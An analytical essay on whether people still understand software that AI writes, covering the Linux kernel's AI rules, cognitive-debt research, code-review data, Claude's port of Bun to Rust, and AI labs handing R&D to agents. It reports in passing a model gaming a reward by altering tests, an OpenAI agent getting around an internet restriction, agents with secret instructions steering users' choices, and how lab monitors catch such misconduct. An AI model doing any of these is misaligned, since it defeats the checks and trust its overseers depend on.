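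His main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and Group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and Group A's personal advice. Even so, several of its most important proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. Group B wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Each time, Group A saw the problem at once and suggested a simple solution within the existing structure.

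Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without Group A's help. When Naur saw it again about ten years later, its original structure was still visible, but many additions of different kinds had made that structure ineffective.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documents alone, however complete, so a new team would usually do better to throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. In his view, newcomers could acquire the theory only by working alongside people who had it, much as BNR's programmers had to keep visiting George.

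Naur's compiler example is weak evidence for such a strong claim. He does not name the groups, and Group A was judging proposals to change its own work. Group B may have been less able or more rushed. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, Parnas and Clements (1986) trust documents more than Naur does, provided that they record which alternatives the designers rejected and why. Naur could answer that Group B had such documents and used them poorly.

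Programmers have also worked out a good deal about code after its authors had gone. In *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), Michael Feathers recommends writing tests that record what an unfamiliar program does now, so that programmers can notice when a later change alters its behavior. In 1977, John Lions, a lecturer in Sydney who had not written any of Unix, published a commentary on about 9,000 lines of its kernel. Many programmers learned from it how an operating system works.

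If a theory is the ability to explain and alter a program, these examples refute the claim that recovering one is "strictly impossible". They do not show that Lions arrived at the same theory as Unix's original programmers, and 9,000 lines is a small part of 40 million. Recovery seems to be a matter of degree. The reason for a choice is the hardest part to recover, as with the Pentium's missing table entries. A new team can work from a reason it invents, which is safe until the original reason turns out to matter.

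### The kernel's rules on AI

Linux developers have had to decide who is responsible for a patch that an AI model wrote. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), senior maintainers insisted on human accountability at a 2025 meeting, and written rules followed with Linux 7.0. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the code.

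By signing off on a patch, a contributor legally certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence, which they can do honestly without knowing how the code works. A separate document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to reviewers. A maintainer who has doubts can ask for a fuller explanation or leave the patch until later. There is no other check, so a contributor with a good enough model could pass the reviewer's questions on to it and send back its answers.

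The rules are stricter about bugs that an AI assistant finds. The assistant should try to reproduce any nontrivial bug and to write and test a fix. It must state what it could not test and leave it to a person to send the report. The reason, according to the documentation, is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

At first, contributors also had to label AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" line that named the model. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* reduced the label to "LLM", for large language model, because the names gave companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. In October the maintainers agreed to drop the label. The news site LWN found it on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10 percent, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).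 One senior maintainer guessed that 90 percent of contributors were using such models. By November the published rules no longer mentioned the label, though contributors are still supposed to say in their covering messages where the content came from.

Torvalds defended the decision by comparing AI models to compilers and text editors, which nobody has to declare. The comparison is as weak here as it is for chip design, but his argument does not depend on it. He asks that people understand what they submit, and a label cannot show whether they do. His own first AI-assisted patch is a good example. It speeds up cases where many processors read the same file at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*. He had written his own draft solution in early 2024 and had run it on his laptop ever since, so he was well prepared to judge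 what the model produced. A contributor who asks for a patch to code he has never studied is not well prepared to judge the result, and may take on what programmers have begun to call cognitive debt, a shortfall in the understanding needed to work on the software later.

The rules leave maintainers with more to read. In November 2026 Torvalds said that AI fixes accounted for much of a new test release, and Tom's Hardware reported as an encouraging sign that AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber AI bug reports in one part of the kernel. The same month Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at the chip designer ARM who has written a book on Linux's memory management, stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. According to CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026), he blamed the volume of AI-made patches and divided the work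 among four other people. Stoakes understands memory management as well as before, and his book is still available, but contributors in those other areas can no longer count on him to read a patch and tell them what is wrong with it.

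## Software written by AI and what its developers understand

In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, who teaches computer science at the University of Victoria in Canada, described a team of students on her entrepreneurship course who were building a software product and adding features as fast as they could. In the seventh or eighth week they got stuck, because even simple changes broke something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together.

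Naur thought that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The team Storey describes was still together and its program was about two months old, but none of the people who had built it could answer questions about it. Storey offers the team as an example of what can happen when AI speeds up programming. However, she does not say how much of the code AI wrote, and beginners in a hurry had the same problem long before AI.

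### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Since 1992, programmers have used the term *technical debt* for the extra work that hastily written code creates later. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) adds two more kinds of debt. Cognitive debt lies in people and grows when a team's shared understanding fades faster than the team renews it. Intent debt lies in documents and grows when nobody records the goals, limits and reasons behind a design.

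The clinic's water tank illustrates all three kinds of debt. If the pump controller's code is tangled, the clinic has technical debt. If the code is tidy but nobody can say what a shorter delay would do, it has cognitive debt. If the logbook has no note about ripples, it has intent debt. Each debt can add to the others. Without the note, a new programmer misunderstands the delay and makes a bad change, which leaves the code harder for the next person to follow.

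Storey writes that software development has never required anyone to understand a whole system, only that a team share enough understanding to make changes safely. She accepts that programmers have always had gaps in their understanding, but thinks the gaps can now grow faster and are harder to notice. Someone who writes code, even bad code, has to work out what it should do, whereas someone who accepts generated code can skip that step. She cites Shaw and Nave, who found that people who accept AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. Team members may also lose track of who knows what if they ask an AI model instead of each other.

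Several readers, including Michael Würsch, objected that the loss is just a result of poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, thorough tests and a documented architecture should prevent it. Storey agreed in principle but replied that the incentives are changing, because AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to deliberately limit how much it adds.

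Würsch is right about the remedies, since Storey's own list consists largely of old practices, such as pair programming, walking colleagues through the code and writing down reasons. Storey's reply depends on the claim that even undisciplined teams used to gain some understanding by writing the code. If people learn as much from prompting a model and reading its output, they lose no understanding by using AI.

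### Experiments with individual programmers

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this directly. They checked a survey of 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well people understood code they had written themselves.

The study's 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each got three small Java programming tasks: removing the final line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one task by themselves and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They did not tell participants that a comprehension test would follow, so that they would not study the code more closely than usual. The experimenter then put four errors into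 each of the participant's two programs, and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. A typical error changed a plus to a minus. The participants had to find the errors without running the code or looking anything up.

| | Own code | Code from the chatbot | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
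| Time per error, adjusted for experience and task | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

After the adjustment, people took 22 percent less time per error in their own code than in code from the chatbot. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and its plausible range is about 1 to 38 percent. The evidence that people were faster with chatbot code than with unseen code is much stronger (p < 0.001). So people who prompt for code learn a good deal about it, though probably somewhat less than if they had written it.

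Participants took nearly 25 minutes to write the program without the chatbot and under 15 with it. When they had used the chatbot, they spent half a minute longer searching for errors and missed more of them. Using AI still seems worthwhile for a program this short, which anyone can relearn in a few minutes. The researchers concede that they may have measured memory as much as understanding, since a person who remembers typing a plus sign can spot the minus without knowing how the invoice works.

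The average combines participants who used the chatbot in different ways. Those who wrote their own prompts and kept less of the generated code found errors faster than those who pasted in the task description and accepted the result. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the people who pasted may have been less interested or less able to begin with. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who called the rest "a problem for my future self" because the tests had passed.

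Another experiment, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), points to the same difference. As Oertel and colleagues describe it, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially those who had let the assistant write the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the study's finding that AI did not make developers significantly more efficient on average.

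Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website. Some used a chatbot, and others used a coding agent, which writes and edits the files itself. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. This is the best evidence that delegation itself reduces understanding, because the experiment compared tools that take over different amounts of the work, whereas participants in the other studies decided how much to delegate.

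Two smaller studies found little or no difference in comprehension. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people tasks in an existing program and found that they performed better with GitHub's Copilot assistant but understood the program no better. Those who checked their work often understood it more. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference between working with and without AI among 21 participants, but those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to a new task. Neither study is strong evidence that AI makes no difference, because a larger study by Oertel and colleagues, which compared each of its 35 participants with themselves, barely detected a difference of a fifth.

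All five experiments measure individuals on small tasks, not teams on large systems. Oertel's participants had no colleagues to ask and did not have to know how their code would affect anyone else's. The chatbot was also weak by 2026 standards. In ten trials it never solved the grading task from the description alone, so participants had to step in and probably learned something by doing so. An agent that gets everything right the first time gives its user less reason to examine the code. But Oertel and colleagues note that a better model might also write code that is easier to follow because it is closer to what people expect.

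### What developers report about their teams

If one member of a team doesn't understand a piece of code, another may. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich, Storey and colleagues (2026) note that problems start only when nobody on the team understands the code. They looked for signs of this in 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by working developers.

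In these accounts, the gap in understanding stays hidden while the code works and the tests pass, and shows when somebody has to change the code or repair it under pressure. One author contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Another points out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of her knowledge survives in notes, old messages and her own memory, but when a session with an AI model ends, any reasoning it contained is lost. A team could avoid that loss by saving the session, and some developers propose extracting the decisions from such conversations.

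The developers suggest many remedies. One developer never generates more code than he can review in a sitting. Others want authors to explain how a change can fail and why they chose that approach before anyone accepts it. A third idea is to check every three months whether two engineers can explain each of the files that change most often. Nobody in the review had compared teams that follow these proposals with teams that don't.

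The researchers found the articles by searching for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding". A developer whose team understood its AI-written code had little reason to write an article containing those words. The review therefore shows what forms the problem takes but not how common it is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. One complaint they report is that code review no longer spreads knowledge as it used to, and other studies provide figures on this.

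### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Code review should leave at least two people, the author and the reviewer, who know something about every change. When AI writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who reads it closely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company with several hundred engineers that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged *pull requests* (proposed changes that the company has accepted into its code). The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

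The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and had doubled after roughly nine months of use. By April 2026, when the company came close to its target, it was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. At these rates, if an engineer's output doubled from 100 changes to 200, the number that no other person had reviewed would rise from 11 to 64. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

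Yet the company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes than before. This is the study's best evidence against Storey's worry, since AI wrote most of the code, people read less of it, and quality did not fall as far as anyone could tell. But the steepest rise in AI-written changes came after November 2025, which left only about five months for faults to appear. The gains also came mainly in newer parts of the code and hardly at all in the old parts, where a lack of understanding would probably do the most harm. The company counted only faults that somebody had noticed, and its records do not cover whether its engineers could still explain the new code.

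According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers are adapting to AI, the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code. Supporters of this practice see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting from AI, while opponents want a person to remain accountable at every step.

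### Code review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues mainly propose audits of what developers understand, but they also examined public projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17 percent of pull requests carried some trace of AI. The true share must be higher, because many developers leave no trace. The median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183 percent.

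People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. This gap disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor, so it may not mean that AI-written code gets less human attention.

A hypothetical project shows how this can happen. One developer submits 100 AI-written changes, and colleagues review 70 of them. Ten other developers submit ten each, and colleagues review 81 of those 100. Colleagues therefore review 75.5 percent of all changes, but the average review rate per developer is 80 percent, because the prolific developer is only one of the eleven people in that average. The gap may come from a few people who submit many changes rather than from a general tendency to accept AI-written code without review. In that case, most developers have their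 changes reviewed at a higher rate than the per-change figure, but unreviewed changes still go into the product, whoever submitted them.

Data from the most prolific accounts support this reading. Bodkin and colleagues separately examined 42 "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit many changes and had at least 300 accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30 percent by the end of the study period. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to a median of 40 percent. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone, so some of the changes may be routine updates that need little thought.

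Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had dropped to 36 percent of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. With so much more code to read, reviewers may well have been paying less attention, but the decline doesn't prove it, because a reviewer can understand a clear change without commenting on it. Some of the decline for changes without signs of AI may also come from undetected AI-written changes.

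The company's human review rate fell by 21 points, while the rate for ordinary changes in the open-source projects barely moved. The company had an output target and far more AI-written code. Open-source maintainers have no such target and can leave a change waiting, as the Linux maintainers do. Whether people keep reading AI-written code may therefore depend as much on what their managers reward as on the tools.

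### Half a million lines in eleven days

Storey's students lost their understanding of a small program they had made themselves, whereas Jarred Sumner and his team already knew the design of a very large program well when he had AI rewrite it.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a web browser. Sumner started it in April 2021 and wrote the first version in about a year, without AI, in a language called Zig. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun into another language, Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, so he is not a neutral witness.

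Sumner wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because of memory bugs. In Zig, the programmer must specify when the program releases each piece of memory. If it does so too early, another part of the program may keep using memory that now holds something else, and if it never does, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse it. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite them by hand, with no time to fix other bugs.

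Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn each common Zig pattern into Rust, and had it write the conclusions into a guide. Claude then went through the data structures in the code to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded that in a second file. Sumner read both documents. After a trial on three files, he set Claude to work on all 1,448.

The first attempt failed within minutes because instances of Claude working side by side kept undoing one another's changes. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid the commands responsible and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 instances on each. At their fastest, they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, so the instances fixed the compiler errors, got the main commands running and worked through the failing tests. Sumner spent most of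 that time watching the output for mistakes. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand.

Sumner says the port took eleven days, starting on 4 May 2026, while other accounts say six. In an earlier announcement, *Bun Runtime Rewritten in Rust*, Sumner said that 99.8 percent of the existing tests passed on one common type of Linux, and promised a longer article. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates that promise to 9 May, the sixth day. The port therefore probably took six days to reach that pass rate and eleven to finish.

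### How Sumner checked the new code

The compiler ruled out many memory faults. Bun's tests, which make about a million checks, were written in neither Zig nor Rust, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new programs. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code before it was added. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

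In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection. The library closes the connection a moment later and uses its memory until then. But Rust would have released that memory as soon as the current block of code ended, so the library would have used memory that had already been released and then released it again. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewing instance noticed the fault. Like the overflow at the clinic, it arose between two parts that were each behaving normally.

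These checks are weaker than the equivalence checking of a processor's circuits, because even a million tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The reviewers were also copies of the model that wrote the code. Withholding the author's reasoning from them made them less likely to repeat a particular argument, but they would still miss any errors that the model itself tends to miss. For the same reason, Wheeler's defence against a corrupted compiler needs a second compiler from a different source.

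### Who understands the Rust version

Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a line-by-line machine translation of the Zig, although a Rust programmer starting from scratch would have written it differently. He wanted to keep the same architecture so that his team could still maintain the program. Because the design stayed the same, most of the team's theory of the program remained valid. An engineer who knew where the old program handled network connections, and why it did so that way, can find the corresponding Rust file and expect the same reasons to apply.

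No one can have read all the new code carefully. The port added more than a million lines, and reading a million at one per second would take eleven and a half days without sleep, slightly longer than the port took. The team's understanding is weakest where Rust required a decision that Zig had left open, especially about when the program may release memory. Claude made those decisions, and Sumner read the file that lists them. Rust's compiler now enforces many of them, which Zig's could not do, but parts of the translation use a feature that switches off some of its checks.

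An engineer who gets lost in the code has unusually good ways to recover, because the Zig version still exists, the same tests apply to both versions, and the man who designed the program works on the team. The port is therefore weak evidence about software that AI designs from a short request. Storey's students had far less code, but they had no older version to compare it with and nobody who could explain why it was built that way.

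Sumner's team first released the Rust version as a "canary", a build for people willing to try unfinished software. On 19 July 2026 Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files. That copy was running Bun 1.4.0, which did not yet have a regular release. He concluded that the new code was already running on millions of devices, apparently without much trouble.

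Two months without apparent problems is weak evidence that people understand the program. Storey's students did not notice their problem until they tried to change something. Sumner plans to rework the Rust gradually after version 1.4 is released, partly to remove code that bypasses the compiler's checks. To do that safely, someone will have to know why each piece of that code is there.

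## AI laboratories and who understands the code that builds the models

Anthropic, where Sumner works, also has Claude write most of the code used to build the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own agents in much the same way. A fault in the training code can be harder to find than a fault in Bun that crashes someone's program, because it can change the model itself, and nobody can find that change by reading the model's weights.

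### What a laboratory builds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model does what its makers want. People have traditionally designed the training system, which has at least five parts.

| Part | What it does | Who could usually explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Gathers text and other material, removes duplicates and junk, and sets how much of each kind to use | Data engineers |
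| Training code | Spreads the calculation over thousands of chips, adjusts the weights and copes when a chip fails | Infrastructure engineers, and the researchers who chose the method |
| Reward signals | Score the model's attempts at a task, so that training can make high-scoring behaviour more likely | The researchers who wrote the tasks and the scoring programs |
| Evaluations | Test what the model can do and how it behaves | Evaluation and safety researchers |
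| Monitoring | Watches training runs for faults, and agents for misconduct | Engineers on call and security staff |

The division of labour varies between companies, and at a small one the same person may do the work listed in several rows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people wrote code and documents on laptops in the company's early years, from 2021 to 2023. Each part therefore had a human author whom colleagues could ask about it.

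OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that a model improves only when all the steps go right together, but several steps can also go wrong together without lowering the scores. Suppose the scoring program used in training gives full marks for a coding task whenever the tests pass, and the model learns to pass by altering the tests. If the evaluation uses the same program, the model will score well there too. Training and evaluation are both working as intended, so to catch the problem, somebody has to know that they share a scoring program and then look at what the model did.

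Nobody has ever understood the finished weights part by part, as Welsh pointed out to Langdon. That was already true when people typed every line of training code, so the question here concerns the system around the weights. That system matters more because the weights are opaque: people have to judge a model largely by how they trained it and how it did in tests, and their judgement is only as good as their understanding of the training and testing code.

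### How much of the work AI does

The laboratories publish figures on how much of this work they have passed to AI. Each company chooses its own measures, and nobody outside has fully checked the figures. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) gathered many of these figures for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean that companies gradually delegate AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new models, to AI agents.

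| Self-reported measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| Anthropic: share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | 5.7 (reported November 2026) |

Anthropic's May figure is Claude's share of the lines of code that went into production. Before February 2025 that share was in the low single digits. The company considers the figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically.

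Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would have merged 800 in 2026, and if Claude wrote 80 percent of them, the engineer did not write 640 of those lines. Anthropic warns that line counts almost certainly exaggerate the gain in productivity, but they don't exaggerate the amount of reading, because a line that achieves little takes as long to read as any other.

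Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At the level below, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close direction and people put them together. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work is at one of these levels or higher, but the company reports no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet every requirement in the definition of "leads" without understanding the work.

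iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) defines an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous running by one agent. At 5.7 agent-workdays for each day a researcher works, agents run for about 46 hours, equivalent to roughly two agents running day and night. Some of those hours go into failed attempts, so the researcher does not gain 5.7 days of finished work. The researcher also can't have watched all 46 hours. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running 16 or more.

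METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Later in the year, METR examined Anthropic using internal data and interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for most of the speedup. This makes the laboratories' claims of heavy AI use easier to believe, but Pistillo and colleagues complain that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the published assessment. METR also did not measure how well the staff understood their code, only how fast they were improving the models.

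### Questions that colleagues no longer ask

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, when researchers could bring them experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped the sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. As far as the company knows, they have not taken those questions to another channel where people answer.

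OpenAI attributes the missing questions to its agents being very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Many of the questions were probably routine, about error messages and settings, and an engineer who has explained the same error 50 times learns little from explaining it again. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI estimates its agents succeed at answering technical questions 72 percent of the time.

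But the person who answers a question can also learn from it. George must have learned a good deal about the switch from the BNR programmers' questions, and teams at Pratt & Whitney heard about changed loads from neighbours they already talked to. If a researcher asks an agent how to use the data-processing code for an unusual purpose, the agent may answer perfectly, but the engineer responsible for that code will never hear about that purpose. Similarly, an Anthropic employee complains in *When AI builds itself* that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness". The employee says Claude is faster, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

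Both explanations can be true, and counting posts cannot separate them. OpenAI could learn more by sorting the questions by type. If only the routine questions had disappeared, and researchers still asked one another why a part works as it does or how changing their own part would affect another team's, the loss would be small. If those questions had disappeared too, the company could check whether faults at the boundaries between teams had become more common, as at Pratt & Whitney, and whether researchers still knew who was responsible for the parts they depend on.

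The 72 percent figure provides another check. If agents fail at more than a quarter of technical questions, some of those questions should still reach a person. A researcher who recognises a bad answer can ask a colleague, but one who misses the error will act on it, so a quiet help channel doesn't show that the agents' answers were right.

### What staff say about reading code

A few people at the laboratories have said publicly that they no longer read much of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code and that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models carry out. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. He thought people had still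 been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on good days everything is automated and their own work seems not to matter, and on bad days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

This testimony comes from four people at companies with thousands of employees, and others quoted them because their remarks were striking. Engineers who carefully read every change have little reason to say so. Anthropic took its quotations from internal discussions and presents them as individual views. The testimony is good evidence that some staff have lost track of their work, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many.

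People can also understand a system without reading its code. Chip designers use an equivalence checker instead of reading gates, and Torvalds, who reads few patches, relies on maintainers who are supposed to have read the rest. Selsam's remark that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" is more worrying. If a model writes an experiment, runs it and summarises the results, the researcher has no independent way to notice that the summary is wrong.

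Anthropic acknowledged the risk more formally in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and dangers published in February 2026. Pistillo and colleagues quote its warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The quoted warning does not specify how often this happens.

### What the monitoring figures count

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that people review less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside the laboratories. This figure covers agents' activity as a whole and is not the share of AI-written code that people check.

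It actually concerns transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a session. Both companies use AI monitors to look through these for misconduct, such as sabotaging an experiment or getting around a restriction, and the monitors pass suspicious cases on to people. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's publications that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its coding transcripts get that far. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of them. From these numbers one can estimate the total and the share that people review:

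100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week, of which 50 are 0.0001%

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week, of which 50 are 0.00005%

The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

Reading transcripts for misconduct is different from reading code before accepting it. An agent can follow every rule and still write code that nobody understands, and the monitor would have nothing to flag. An agent can also misbehave in a session whose code the user throws away. The estimate also leaves out the engineer who started the agent, who may have read the whole session and studied the code line by line.

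The laboratories do not publish the share of merged changes that a person has read. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that none of the companies' published measures addresses whether staff understand the code. The closest measure is how often people step in while an agent is working, but a person can step in to report that the program still crashes without knowing why.

### What people still do

The laboratories do not claim that AI runs the whole process. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August 2026. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas, while some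 working on the first stage said they had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

People also have to help with the work itself. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. A second report of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026, estimates that the share of tasks of that length that agents complete without help rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Engineers will usually learn something about the code by correcting these mistakes, and they will have fewer chances to do so as the success rate rises.

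The rate varies greatly with the type of work. Agents managed alone in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that serves finished models to users. Staff are therefore still closely involved in some of the hardest programming. However, researchers probably learn how training behaves partly by watching training runs, and this is the job they can most easily leave to an agent.

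At Anthropic, Claude now checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company tested Claude on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. People had let all of those bugs through, so for some faults a model may protect users better than a colleague who understands the code, even though the model understands nothing in the human sense.

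The test is limited because Anthropic already knew which changes had caused incidents and reports no count of false alarms. A chat service is also easier to judge than training code, because users notice when it breaks, while a subtly wrong reward signal might only make the model slightly worse. The reviewer would also have missed the other two thirds. Claude writes most of the code too, so as a reviewer it may miss the same errors it makes as an author, which was also a weakness of the checks on Bun.

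There is pressure to reduce human involvement further. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues cite another Anthropic report, which found that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to reply. Every explanation an engineer asks for before approving a change adds to the wait.

### The laboratories and the five tests

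No public evidence shows what share of a laboratory's training code somebody there could explain, so outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories have *coverage*. One of Anthropic's success stories gives reason to doubt that they do. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If that engineer checked all the fixes during the month's 22 working days, each got about 13 minutes. That may be enough to confirm that a small change is harmless, but hardly enough to learn the code around it. However, many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, including in how easily another engineer can understand it and build on it. If they are right, people could learn most of it when they needed to.

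*Integration* is even harder to judge. The people who choose the methods and set the priorities presumably know in outline how data, training, rewards and evaluations fit together. The experts at Pratt & Whitney had similar knowledge of their own system, but they missed interfaces that the teams found by working on the details. If agents do the detailed work at a laboratory, they may find such an interface first, and whether any person hears about it depends on what the agents report and who reads it. The laboratories have published nothing on how often this happens.

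The evidence on *access* is better. Agents answer at any hour, and the specialists still work at the company. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet connection. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. It is less clear whether the person an engineer reaches still understands the part. Someone who approved 40 changes to it last month without studying them is easy to find but may not be able to explain much about it.

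*Answerability* is formally strong, because people approve the work that Claude leads and senior staff decide on releases, but the approval means little if they simply follow the model's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people's agents had secret instructions to favour an option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. They also note that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. An engineer can accept the blame for a change he didn't understand, as the Linux rules oblige him to, but his word is then no evidence that the change is safe.

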